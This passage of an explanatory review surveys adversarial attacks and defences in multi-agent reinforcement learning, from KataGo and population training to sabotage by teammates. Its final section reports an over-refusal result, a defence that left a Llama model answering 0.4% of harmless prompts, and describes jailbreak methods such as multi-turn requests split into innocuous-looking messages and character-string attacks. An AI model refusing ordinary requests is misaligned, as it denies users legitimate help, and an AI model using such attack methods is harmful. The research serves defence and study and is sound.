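Results against the final victim of the nine rounds were also mixed. One of the new attackers passed a 60% win rate against it at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, less compute than the original attacker had needed to learn to exploit the original victim. But the new attacker stopped improving well before it could beat the victim at 4,096 visits. So the defence made a strong attack harder against a victim with plenty of search, but did little to protect a victim that has to move quickly.

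The compute an attack needs is hard to predict because attackers do not improve steadily. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even when its opponent used many visits.

Tseng and colleagues suggest two ways forward besides attacks that need less compute. One is to keep updating the victim while it is in use, so that an attacker no longer faces a fixed target. The other is to replace ordinary self-play with training against a population of opponents or with methods designed to find an equilibrium directly.

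The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, by which time KataGo had begun releasing larger, stronger networks. Shin's match in July 2026 tested how well a newer KataGo plays against a strong human, but not how it responds to an attacker trained to beat it.

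## Training against many opponents

Tseng and colleagues suggested replacing self-play with either population training, in which an agent practises against a maintained set of different opponents, or training that aims directly at a Nash equilibrium. Researchers have developed several versions of these methods, which differ in which causes of self-play's failures they address: cycling, policies that no small change improves, or positions that self-play never reaches.

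### Learning to beat the average opponent

A deep learning version of fictitious play needs some way to compute the reply to the opponent's average past play and to remember that average. Neural fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016, gives each player a separate network for each job:

1. At the start of a game, each player picks one of its two networks. Most of the time it picks the average network, and otherwise the best-response network.
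2. The best-response network learns from recent games by reinforcement learning. Its opponent mostly uses an average network, so it learns to beat the opponent's average play.
3. When a player uses its best-response network, it saves the moves in a memory that keeps a random sample from the whole of training.
4. The average network learns to imitate the moves in that memory.

Developers deploy the average network. This addresses cycling without storing every old version of the agent, because the average retains old strategies that the latest reply has dropped. It does less about the other two causes, since the best-response network may still settle on a mediocre reply, and the players don't practise in positions that neither has learned to reach.

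### Choosing how much each opponent counts

Fictitious play gives every past version the same weight, including early ones that no good player would use. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, calculates the weights instead. Each player has a population of policies, and each iteration goes as follows:

1. Play every policy in one population against every policy in the other, and record the average results in a payoff matrix.
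2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player picks a policy from its population. The equilibrium gives each policy a probability, which may be zero.
3. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other population with these probabilities.
4. Add the new policies to the populations and start again.

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents fictitious self-play and PSRO as the same procedure with different rules for choosing among old opponents.

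One example is a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, the well. Rock and scissors fall into the well and lose to it, while paper covers the well and beats it. The table shows the row player's score.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Well | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose both populations contain rock, paper and scissors, but not yet the well. The equilibrium is an equal mix of the three moves. A new policy trained against that mix learns to play the well, which wins two rounds in three and loses the other, averaging +1/3. PSRO adds the well to both populations and solves the larger matrix. The new equilibrium is an equal mix of paper, scissors and the well. It excludes rock, which does no better than the well against any move and worse against two of them. No reply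 to the new mix averages more than 0, so its exploitability is 0. Equal weights on all four moves would leave an exploitability of 1/4, because paper averages +1/4 against that mix.

Step 3 is the same calculation as training an adversarial policy against a frozen victim, which here is the current mix. Every iteration of PSRO therefore includes an attack. PSRO also keeps old policies, which prevents the kind of cycling in which an agent loses the ability to beat them.

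PSRO can also escape a policy that no small change improves, because a new policy can start from a different point. In the fencing game where self-play settled on neither feinting nor lunging, a new policy that starts by doing each half the time learns to do both. PSRO would then give this policy all the weight. Practising against it would not have improved the old agent, because in that game the agent's own moves affect its score the same way against every opponent.

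With exact replies and finitely many policies, PSRO eventually reaches an equilibrium, but it may have to collect an enormous number of policies first. In practice, the replies are far from exact. Karthikeyan and Pant (*DiffFP*, 2025) point out that developers with a limited budget must cut each training round short, which fills the population with poorly trained policies.

### Adding dedicated exploiters

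AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the video game StarCraft II, used a population called a league. As Ding describes it, the league has three types of agent:

- Main agents, the ones that developers want to deploy, train against themselves and all earlier agents in the league.
- Main exploiters train to beat the main agents.
- League exploiters train against all earlier agents, looking for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

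Training against past versions protects against cycling. The exploiters don't need to play well against everybody, so they can look for odd strategies that lead a main agent into unfamiliar positions. AlphaStar's exploiters also restarted periodically from a network that imitated human players, so they could find strategies that gradual changes would miss. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official server in 2019, but that rank measures strength against ordinary opponents.

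League training also favours practice opponents that are hard to beat, a method called prioritised fictitious self-play. In one common version, an opponent's weight is (1 − x)², where x is the agent's win rate against it. An opponent the agent beats half the time gets 25 times the weight of one it beats 90% of the time.

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) used this rule to train three simulated drones to catch a fourth. Half of the practice games were against the latest opponent and half against older ones. The resulting pursuers caught an evader trained by plain self-play in 93.3% of 10,000 episodes, while the pursuers that had trained alongside that evader caught it in only 50.9%. This is good evidence that practice against older opponents made the pursuers stronger in general. The test didn't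 measure how they would do against an evader trained specifically to escape them.

### Pulling the players towards an equilibrium

Changing the reward is another way to prevent cycling. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. The victim wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ, and at equilibrium both players show heads half the time. Suppose the victim starts at 70% heads and its opponent at 50%, and both adjust their probabilities by equally small gradient steps. The opponent moves towards tails, the victim follows, the opponent turns back towards heads, and so on. After 157 updates with a step size of 0.01, the victim has cycled round to about 73% heads, slightly further from equilibrium than it started.

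DeepNash, which Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, prevents this circling by comparing each player with a reference policy. When the victim takes action a and its opponent takes action b, the victim's reward becomes

r − λ·log[ π(a) / π_ref(a) ] + λ·log[ α(b) / α_ref(b) ]

Here π_ref and α_ref are the two reference policies, and λ sets the size of a penalty. The penalty lowers a player's reward when it takes an action more often than its reference policy does, and raises the other player's reward by the same amount. Training continues until both policies converge. These policies then become the new references, and training starts again.

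In matching pennies with λ = 1 and the same starting policies as references, the players first settle at about 61% heads for the victim and 40% for the opponent. When those policies become the new references, the players settle at 50% and 39%, and after another update they settle at 45% and 45%. The players still circle, but each new pair of references is at least a quarter closer to the equilibrium than the last. The latest policies therefore approach the equilibrium, so developers don't have to average over old versions.

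DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces. It ranked in the top three on an online platform with strong human players. Its training alters the reward to stop the players' strategies from cycling, but this doesn't lead either player to seek unfamiliar positions.

### A fresh attack on a population-trained victim

A victim that beats every opponent in its own population may still lose to a new attacker. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested for this in two small zero-sum games.

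In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score points by hitting each other with a beam of light. Simple Push also has two players, a defender who knows which of two landmarks is the real target and an aggressor who does not. The aggressor earns more when the defender is far from the target and less when the aggressor itself is far from it.

Czempin and Gleave trained one main agent against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They alternated between updating the opponents against a frozen main agent and updating the main agent against all the frozen opponents. Earlier work by Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues had found little benefit from large populations of adversaries, possibly because the adversaries split a fixed amount of training. Czempin and Gleave therefore trained every opponent for as many steps as the main agent, which takes n +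 1 times as many steps in total as training the main agent alone.

They then froze the main agents and attacked them with Gleave and colleagues' method. They trained five victims for each setting for 25 million steps, and three attackers against each victim for up to 50 million.

| | Laser Tag | Simple Push |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of population tested | 20, 40, 60 and 80 | 2, 4, 8 and 16 |
| Attack on self-play victims | attacker ahead after under 15 million steps on average | attacker earns almost twice the normal return after 25 million |
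| Attack on population-trained victims | almost twice as many steps needed with 80 opponents | attacker earns about the normal return after 25 million |
| Benefit of a larger population | more steps needed, with shrinking gains | none beyond 2 opponents |
| Total training compared with the main agent alone | 21 to 81 times | 3 to 17 times |

The result for Simple Push is encouraging. Training against two opponents was enough that an attacker had to train for at least as long as the victim to do better than a normal opponent. Even after 50 million steps, the attacks were not very strong. The figures in the table are for victims that play the aggressor. Defenders trained by self-play were already fairly robust, and an attacker needed about 20 million steps to match a normal aggressor. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the aggressor is easier to fool because it has to watch the defender to learn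 which landmark is the target.

The attack on Simple Push only worked after Czempin and Gleave added a channel for the players to send each other messages. The messages don't affect the landmarks, the players' movements or the rewards, so the best policy ignores them. Attackers succeeded when they could choose from at least 50 possible messages, but not when they had only a few. This suggests that the more of a victim's inputs an attacker controls, the more vulnerable the victim is. It is better evidence than the comparison of Ants and humanoids because the bodies and the physics stayed the same. The channel may also explain why two opponents were enough, since learning to ignore a useless channel probably doesn't require many examples.

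In Laser Tag, training against 80 opponents took about 2 billion steps (81 × 25 million), but an average successful attack then needed only up to 15 million more steps than before. Czempin and Gleave argue that developers can often manage this much training, because they tend to have more computing power than an attacker and can limit how often outsiders query the agent. That is reasonable for a service that runs on the developer's own computers, but the argument doesn't apply once an attacker has a copy of the agent, as with KataGo.

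When the attackers trained for longer, the self-play victims ended up looking more robust than the population-trained ones, which reversed the earlier order. The attackers came to beat the population-trained victims on average, but their average score against the self-play victims fell after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave think this fall may come from unstable training of the attackers. It wouldn't protect a victim from a real attacker, who could save the policy at regular intervals and use the best version.

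The self-play victims in Laser Tag also varied widely, and some resisted the attack although they had trained in the same way as those that failed. A developer could therefore train several agents by self-play, attack each one, and keep the most robust. The five self-play victims and their fifteen attackers took at most 875 million steps in total, less than half the number needed for one agent with 80 opponents. The chosen agent might only have faced weak attackers by chance, so the developer would need to attack it again with new ones.

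### Letting the attacker learn faster

Liu and colleagues propose training against only one opponent but trying to ensure that it is always the most damaging one. In the basic version, the attacker trains until it finds a best response to the current victim. The victim then takes one small gradient step to improve its score against that attacker, and the attacker finds a new best response.

In matching pennies, the best response to a victim that shows 70% heads is to show tails every time. With the same step size as before, the victim moves two percentage points towards tails at each update and reaches 50% after ten updates. It then moves back and forth within two points of 50%, so its exploitability stays at or below 0.04. Smaller steps would keep it closer to 50%.

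Finding a complete best response before every update takes too long in most games. A faster method updates both players at every step but gives the attacker a much larger step size, which Liu and colleagues call timescale separation. Because the victim changes slowly, the attacker always has time to adapt, and the victim trains against something close to its worst opponent. If both learned at the same speed, their strategies could cycle, as in the earlier example.

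Liu and colleagues prove that both versions lead to the most robust policy. Suppose training produces victims π₁, π₂, …, π_T. For any target δ above zero, suitable step sizes and a large enough T guarantee that

[ exploitability(π₁) + … + exploitability(π_T) ] / T ≤ δ

This also holds when the attacker controls the other agent only part of the time, if exploitability is calculated for an attacker with the same limit. In the basic version, T grows in proportion to 1/δ², so halving δ takes four times as many updates. In the version that needs less computation, halving δ requires making the attacker's steps about 16 times smaller and the victim's about 256 times smaller.

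The theorem depends on restrictive conditions. It covers policies that store a separate probability for every action in every state, rather than neural networks, and T grows with the number of states. It also requires a limit on the mismatch coefficient, which compares how often certain policies visit a state with how often episodes start there. Every game of Go starts from an empty board, so any later position has a starting probability of zero. This makes the coefficient infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The bound applies to the average over all versions, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to draw a version at random from the training history. Liu and colleagues say that existing techniques would extend the proof to the last version and to gradients estimated from sampled games.

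Their experiments go beyond these conditions. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, victims that trained against exact best responses became robust fastest and ended with the lowest exploitability. The version that needs less computation came close when the attacker's step size was large enough compared with the victim's, and did better than training at equal speeds. In RoboSumo, the victim's score swung up and down during equal-speed training but settled quickly during two-speed training. Liu and colleagues then froze the RoboSumo victims and trained new attackers that had control at 30%, 70% or all of the steps. These attackers did worse against victims from two-speed training than against victims from equal-speed training, self-play or fictitious play. This is the right kind of test, but it covers only one type of game and one method of attack.

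*PATROL*, a defence that Wenbo Guo and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2023, treats robust training as a search for a Nash equilibrium among all possible policies. They claim a lower bound on the victim's performance against any adversarial policy. Liu and colleagues argue that a developer doesn't need a full equilibrium, because that also requires the attacker's policy to be unexploitable. They add that finding even a local equilibrium can be computationally hard. In a zero-sum game, however, the victim's equilibrium policy guarantees the same score as the most robust policy, so both methods have the same ideal result. A proof about that ideal doesn't show that a particular neural network has reached it, so a developer still has to attack the network to find out.

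### League agents in a fighting game

The most discouraging evidence comes from Street Fighter II, in which two characters fight until one is knocked out or time runs out. Ding's dissertation reprints measurements from FightLadder, a set of fighting games for testing learning agents. Both players used the same character, and the agents in the population methods started from a policy that had learned to fight the game's hardest built-in opponent.

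After training with each method, the researchers took the agents with the highest Elo ratings, froze them, and trained a new attacker against each until the attacker stopped improving. The table gives results for the left-hand and right-hand players. "Independent" means two agents learned against each other's current versions, and "two speeds" means one learned much more slowly than the other.

| Training | Steps (millions) | Best Elo rating | Attacker's wins |
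|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | not given | not given | 99% / 99% |
| Independent | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two speeds | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The league agents were by far the strongest on the left, rated 600 points above the independent agents, a gap that normally means winning about 97% of games. They also trained for about 14 times as many steps. Yet a new attacker beat them 94% of the time on both sides, compared with 96% and 91% for the independent agents. Those differences are within the margins of error, which go up to five percentage points. If the two sides are equally strong and wins and losses count as +1 and −1, losing 94% of games means an exploitability of about 0.88 out of a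 possible 1.

Human players could also beat the agents fairly consistently by combining a defensive posture with well-timed low kicks, although the agents blocked some of their attacks.

This was hard to predict from results inside the league. At one stage of training, the left-hand main agent beat every right-hand opponent, including the dedicated exploiters, except that side's current main agent. An exploiter can only reveal the weaknesses it has found so far, and it has to search while the main agent keeps changing, whereas a new attacker has a fixed target and as much time as it needs.

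Ding concludes that methods such as the league and PSRO can help make agents more robust, because nearly all the agents trained this way did better than the one trained only against the built-in opponent. The improvement was small, in most cases from 99% to between 88% and 97%. Training at two speeds did about as well as independent training, so the advantage Liu and colleagues found in RoboSumo did not appear here.

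The results of this test may not generalise far. The built-in opponents still beat most of the agents, so the agents were not experts with one hidden flaw, and a longer or larger league might do better. The test also measures only how often a fully trained attacker wins, whereas Czempin and Gleave found their improvement in how much training the attacker needs.

Another problem with the attacks on fictitious self-play and PSRO is that each victim was a single policy with a high rating, while the theory behind these methods concerns a mixture of policies. In the game with the well, each of the three moves in the equilibrium loses every round to some reply, although the mixture has an exploitability of 0. A fairer test of PSRO would train the attacker against a policy drawn from the final mixture for each game. This objection doesn't apply to the league, whose main agents are supposed to be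 robust on their own.

The results therefore show that a varied population of any reasonable size, even with its own exploiters, will not make an agent hard to exploit. Diversity made the agents better at the game but left weaknesses that a patient attacker could find. A population may still increase the effort needed to find them.

### Weaker tests of newer agents

Some newer methods report low exploitability or strong results against equilibrium players, but the tests behind these claims are easier to pass. Karthikeyan and Pant's DiffFP is a form of fictitious play for continuous actions such as steering. Many standard policies pick one preferred action and add noise, which works poorly when a car should pass another on the left or the right but not stay in the middle. DiffFP instead uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action through a series of small corrections and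 can produce either good action without the bad one in between. It represents the average opponent by drawing from a store of earlier best responses.

In simulated races, the DiffFP agent started behind its opponent and caught up or overtook in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 for a rival method starting from the same position. Facing up to five unfamiliar cars, the DiffFP agent crashed in 4 of 20 trials and the rival crashed in 11. DiffFP also did well in two small particle games, although not always. In a game of tag, its chasers caught one opponent in 25 of 100 games, while another method's chasers caught the same opponent in 58.

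Karthikeyan and Pant report that DiffFP had the lowest exploitability of the methods they compared, but their own results give a reason to be careful with this measure. In the races, two older methods also seemed to converge to low exploitability, even though one produced cars that drove in circles and the other produced cars that often left the track. A real best response would have beaten these cars easily. Most likely, the learning algorithms that failed to produce good drivers also failed to produce good attackers, so the exploitability estimates were far too low.

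In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against a league of its best past versions, some older versions and a set of deliberately weak players. The agent uses earlier hands against the same opponent to adapt its play. In Leduc poker it won about 1.1 big blinds per hand against weak players, roughly twice as much as an agent trained only against the league, and it nearly broke even against a Nash equilibrium policy.

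Breaking even against an equilibrium policy is weak evidence of robustness. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who plays each move equally often. An equilibrium policy isn't designed to exploit mistakes, so many exploitable players can break even against it. Leduc poker is small enough to calculate a policy's exploitability exactly, which would be a much better test.

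Adapting to opponents also exposes the agent to a new attack, in which an opponent could play badly for a while to mislead it and then change strategy. Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that they have not evaluated the agent under such changing conditions. When an agent departs from equilibrium play to win more from weak players, its risk depends on how well it recognises strong ones.

### What a test in Go would need

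AlphaStar and DeepNash are evidence that league training and regularised learning can produce strong players in very large games. Stratego, which DeepNash plays, has a game tree about 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. But a high ranking against human players is little evidence that a player is hard to exploit, as KataGo's losses showed. In Go, Tseng and colleagues tested alternating attack and defence, but only proposed population training and equilibrium methods.

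The nine rounds were already a partial step towards training against a population of attackers, because each victim's training data still included games against earlier attackers. The ninth attacker still beat every victim. A full population would provide many attackers at once, but they would have to differ in ways that matter for the victim's robustness.

The main unknown is how many opponents are enough. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number depends more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on the size of its state space. But what a person sees as one strategy may count as many in training. A person might count the ring captures that beat KataGo as a single strategy, yet KataGo had to learn each variation almost separately.

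The nine attackers took about 570 GPU-days each to train. At that rate, a population of 80 would take about 45,000 GPU-days, not including the training of a new attacker to test the result. A useful first experiment could be much smaller. Researchers could train two Go programs on a 9-by-9 board with the same total computation, one against a population and the other by self-play, then freeze both and compare how much training a new attacker needs to beat each.

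## Teammates, mixed motives and language models

In a zero-sum game such as Go, a developer can judge an agent by the score it guarantees against any opponent. Drivers, teammates and chatbots, however, share at least some goals with most of those they meet. In these settings, a hostile partner can ruin the outcome for even the best policy, and an agent that prepares only for hostile partners may work badly with everyone else.

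### The cost of preparing for the worst partner

A driver who is determined to hit a self-driving car may succeed whatever the car does. If every policy guarantees the same terrible score, every policy has an exploitability of zero, so exploitability doesn't distinguish good driving from bad. Playing its part in an equilibrium doesn't protect the car either. It is an equilibrium for everyone to drive on the left or for everyone to drive on the right, and a car that has learned one will crash among drivers who follow the other, even though nobody wants a crash.

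Even where policies differ in what they guarantee, the policy with the highest guarantee may be a bad choice. Suppose a robot can either carry a heavy load with a partner or move a lighter one alone. The table shows its score per round.

| The robot's choice | Ordinary partner | Hostile partner |
|---|---|---|
| Carry together | 10 | −10 |
| Work alone | 4 | 2 |

Working alone guarantees the robot at least 2. No mixture guarantees more, because carrying together with probability q lowers the average against a hostile partner to 2 − 12q. But with an ordinary partner, a robot that always works alone gets only 4, when it could get 10 by carrying together. If a share x of partners is hostile, carrying together averages 10 − 20x and working alone averages 4 − 2x. Working alone therefore has the higher average only if more than a third of partners are hostile.

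Over several rounds, the robot can do better by watching its partner. Suppose it carries the load with its partner until the partner first drops it, then works alone. In ten rounds it earns 100 with an ordinary partner, compared with 40 if it always works alone. A hostile partner does most damage by dropping the load immediately, which leaves the robot with −10 + 9 × 2 = 8 instead of the 20 it would earn by always working alone. The robot therefore risks 12 points to gain 60, but this works only if it recognises sabotage quickly and the first act of sabotage isn't a disaster.

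### Adversaries that sabotage the shared task

Self-play is even less likely to expose weaknesses in a cooperative game than in a competitive one. Both players lose reward when one of them makes a mistake, so each learns to avoid situations that its partner handles badly. Training against an adversary can also fail to expose these weaknesses. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows that an adversary rewarded for the victim's failure can simply make the task fail, even though this lowers its own reward in the original game. The paper calls this self-sabotage.

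They illustrate the problem with a small cooperative game of the following kind, in which both players receive the score shown.

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The adversary always plays E. The victim then scores −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn.

Self-sabotage also affects adversarial diversity, a method for producing a varied population of partners. It trains several pairs of agents to score highly within each pair (self-play) but badly when agents from different pairs meet (cross-play). Low cross-play scores are meant to indicate different strategies, but agents can also lower the scores by recognising an unfamiliar partner and obstructing it.

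Earlier researchers tried to prevent this by making cross-play look like self-play, so that agents wouldn't know when to sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues show that sabotage can still arise in a game with only one observation, where agents can't tell the two apart. One action earns 0.9 with the agent's own partner and −1 with a stranger, while another earns 1 and 0. The first action is worse with both partners, but adversarial diversity prefers it because it lowers the cross-play score by much more than the self-play score.

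### Making the adversary rational

The remedy that Lauffer and colleagues propose is to allow only adversaries whose behaviour would make sense with some partner. The adversary solves

min over α of V(π, α), where α must be a best response to some policy π′

Here a best response maximises the adversary's own reward in the original game. In the example above, C is a best response to a victim who plays A, and D to one who plays B, but E is never a best response. If the victim always plays A, the adversary now chooses D, and the victim can improve by playing B more often. It ends up playing A and B equally often, which guarantees 0.5 against any rational partner. That is still less than the 1 it would earn by always playing A with a partner who plays C.

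In a zero-sum game the constraint changes nothing, because the opponent that hurts the victim most is already a best response to it. The constraint also doesn't rule out bullying. In the game of chicken, if one driver goes and the other yields, the one who goes gains 1 and the one who yields loses 1. If both go, both lose 10. Always going is a best response to a victim who yields, so the constraint allows the adversary to do this, and the victim learns to yield.

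The definition also counts even sabotage as a best response to a partner that makes the task hopeless, because every policy scores the same with that partner. Training may rarely lead agents to exploit this loophole, since an agent that earns nothing whatever it does has no reward to learn from.

Rational Policy Gradient applies the constraint by adding another agent, the manipulator, which acts as the adversary's training partner. Each update goes as follows:

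1. A copy of the adversary plays with the manipulator and takes one or more learning steps towards a higher reward of its own.
2. The updated copy plays with the victim, to find out how this learning would affect the victim's score.
3. The manipulator changes its policy so that the adversary's learning will lower the victim's score. The program finds the right change by working backwards through the copy's learning steps.
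4. The real adversary takes a learning step with the manipulator, again to raise its own reward.
5. If the victim is also in training, it takes a step towards a higher score with the adversary.

Only the manipulator aims to hurt the victim, and it never plays with the victim. The adversary always tries to do well with its partner, but the manipulator teaches it habits that clash with the victim's. The adversary also practices a little with the victim, so that the victim is not completely unfamiliar. Developers discard the manipulator after training.

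### Results in Overcooked and other games

In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a shared kitchen. Lauffer and colleagues first tested adversarial diversity in a small layout called the cramped room. Without manipulators, the agents scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others, because they stood in front of the plates to stop an unfamiliar partner from finishing a dish. With manipulators, they scored 240 in both cases. Apparently this layout allows few incompatible strategies, so almost all of the earlier "diversity" was sabotage.

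Rational adversaries can still do great damage. One cut a self-play cook's score in the cramped room from 240 to 4.6. The victim expected both cooks to move around each other clockwise, but the adversary had learned to go anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. The adversary's habit would work well with a partner who shared it, so a developer could reasonably want to fix this weakness.

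Lauffer and colleagues also paired agents from different training runs. In a layout where one cook must pick up ingredients passed by the other, agents from diversity training with manipulators did nearly perfectly in the receiving role with any partner. Self-play agents often scored close to zero with partners from other methods. In simplified versions of the card game Hanabi, however, making self-play more random was enough for separately trained agents to work together much better.

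The clearest comparison of victims comes from STORM, a game in which two players collect red or green coins and earn a point if their colours match when they meet. In the version used for this test, neither player could see the other's position. One rational adversary tried to minimise the victim's score. Another tried to maximise regret, which here means how much better a second agent does with the adversary than the victim does.

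| Victim's training, with manipulators except in self-play | Score in training | Against score-minimising adversary | Against regret-maximising adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Diversity training | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial training | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret training | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The self-play victim was as robust as any against the score-minimising adversary, but not against the other adversary. Regret training gave the best result, although its victims had trained against the same kind of adversary that did the most damage to the others. An ordinary adversary without the constraint reduced every victim's score to 0 by collecting no coins, so its results can't be used to compare them.

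Rational Policy Gradient is not guaranteed to find truly rational strategies, and it can cycle through strategies as self-play does. In rock-paper-scissors, its players stopped cycling only when the manipulator looked more than about eight learning steps ahead. Adding manipulators to diversity training made that training about three times slower.

### One compromised teammate

A rational partner is the wrong model for an agent that an attacker has hijacked. In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Liu, McCalmon and colleagues took over one member of a trained team and left its teammates' observations accurate. They tested three tasks:

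- In cooperative navigation, three agents try to cover three landmarks.
- In physical deception, two agents try to reach a target without revealing it to an opponent.
- In a StarCraft II battle, three soldiers fight three enemies.

They tried four ways of choosing the compromised member's actions. Two disrupted its behaviour, one at random moments and the other when its normal policy strongly preferred one action. The third selected actions expected to most change what its teammates did next, and the fourth selected actions to minimise the team's reward. Some versions had access to the team's policies, and others learned models of them by watching the team.

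The attack timed to strong preferences cut the team's reward by 33% in navigation, 85% to 87% in physical deception and 84% to 89.6% in StarCraft. The study's headline range of 33% to 89.6% covers only this attack, so 33% is not a minimum for all four attacks. In StarCraft, the team's win rate fell from 95.5% to zero when the attacker controlled every action of the compromised soldier. When the attacker controlled the soldier at a quarter of the steps, the win rate fell to between 13.5% and 53%, depending on the attack.

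A team loses something when a member stops helping, however robust the others are. Two soldiers fighting three would probably lose most battles even without interference from the compromised member. The navigation results are better evidence that the compromised member also disrupts its teammates. Without an attack, the three agents covered 1.61 landmarks on average, so two unaffected agents might cover about two thirds of that, or 1.07. Under full control, the team covered 0.49 to 0.69. In one replay, the compromised agent left a landmark just before a teammate arrived at another, and the teammate then stood between the two empty landmarks for the rest of the episode. Testing the team with one agent removed would better separate the loss of that agent's help from the disruption it causes.

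### Preparing for adversaries with unknown aims

One can measure how much of such a loss a team could avoid by training a team that knows which member is compromised and how it will behave. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) use these teams as a benchmark for teams without that knowledge. They argue that preparing only for the worst adversary is a mistake, because a compromised member might be faulty or have some aim other than minimising the team's reward. Their method, BATPAL, prepares a team for adversaries that do different amounts of damage.

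Let π₀ be an ordinary cooperative team, V_max its normal value and V_min its value when a given member does as much damage as possible. The severity of an adversary α that controls this member is

severity = [ V_max − V(π₀, α) ] / (V_max − V_min)

This is 0 for a harmless member and 1 for the most damaging one. Kazari and Dán divide the scale into four levels and train as follows:

1. They train the ordinary team π₀ and keep it as a fixed reference.
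2. For each level, an adversary learns to do as much damage as it can to the team in training, while its damage to π₀ must stay within that level.
3. A network with memory learns to estimate, from what each agent has seen so far, which teammate is compromised, if any, and how severely.
4. The agents learn to act on this estimate, in a mixture of episodes with and without an adversary.

Like the robot that watches its partner, the team can cooperate fully until something seems wrong.

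Kazari and Dán prove a bound on regret, the gap between the team's score and the best possible score against the same adversary. With K levels, a team prepared for the correct level k has a regret of at most (k/K)(V_max − V_min). But the ordinary team π₀ satisfies the same bound without special training, because by definition a level-k adversary lowers its score by no more than this amount. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

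The table compares the methods in a foraging game and a StarCraft battle, each with five agents. Foraging scores are rewards rescaled so that 0.40 becomes 0 and 0.74 becomes 1, and StarCraft scores are win rates. The attacker minimises the team's reward and is new to every team except the one in the last row. EIR-MAPPO also estimates which member is compromised but prepares only for the worst case. Gen-Maxmin is the two-speed training of Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, and RAP trains against a population of adversaries.

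| Training | Foraging, no attack | Foraging, attack | StarCraft, no attack | StarCraft, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| EIR-MAPPO | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Gen-Maxmin | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| RAP | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| BATPAL | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Knows the adversary | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

In foraging without an attack, the three older defences scored well below the ordinary team, and they gained almost nothing under attack. BATPAL kept the full normal score and did better under attack. In StarCraft, it came close to the team that knew its adversary. Some loss in foraging seems unavoidable, since even the team that knew its adversary fell to 0.50 there, about 23% less reward than without an attack.

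Across four games and three adversaries that none of the defences had met in training, BATPAL beat all the other uninformed teams in 11 of 12 comparisons. Kazari and Dán also write that BATPAL almost always outperformed the older defences against the adversaries those defences had trained with, but their results show this in only 7 of 12 cases.

Removing the estimate of who is compromised cut BATPAL's StarCraft win rate against the attacker in the table from 72% to 33%. The method assumes that at most one member is compromised and that this member's aim stays the same throughout an episode. A hijacked agent that cooperates until the team trusts it, then turns on its teammates, would violate the second assumption.

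### Edited prompts and adaptive conversations

A chatbot is in a similar position to the robot with an unknown partner. Most users want an ordinary answer, but a few want help with something harmful, which the model should refuse. For a language model, the closest thing to an observation attack is a small edit to a prompt, such as a spelling change or an added string of characters, that leaves the request unchanged. Another agent can do more than this. It can base each message on the model's last reply and spread a harmful request over several messages that look harmless separately. The model receives every message unaltered, but its own earlier replies have helped shape the conversation.

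*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists results for older defences which suggest that robustness to small edits does not carry over well to attacks that reword the whole request. One such defence, SmoothLLM, runs a model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority. Averaged over three models, it cut the success rate of an attack that adds a computed string of characters from 36% to 16%. Against four attacks that reword the whole request in readable language, it cut the average success rate only from 51% to 48%, and one of the four became more successful. These attacks still deliver each request in a single message.

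Preparing for the worst user can also make a language model less useful to everyone else. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested LLM-LAT, a defence that disturbs a model's internal activity during training. It nearly eliminated harmful replies, but it also cut the share of harmless prompts that a Llama model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

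### Attacker and defender in one training game

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests with a fixed collection of attacks. According to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), models trained this way remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt, and training an attacker and a defender together is a natural next step. Self-RedTeam, the system of Liu, Jiang and colleagues, does this with a single language model that plays both roles:

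1. The attacker receives a plain request, which is harmful half the time and harmless half the time.
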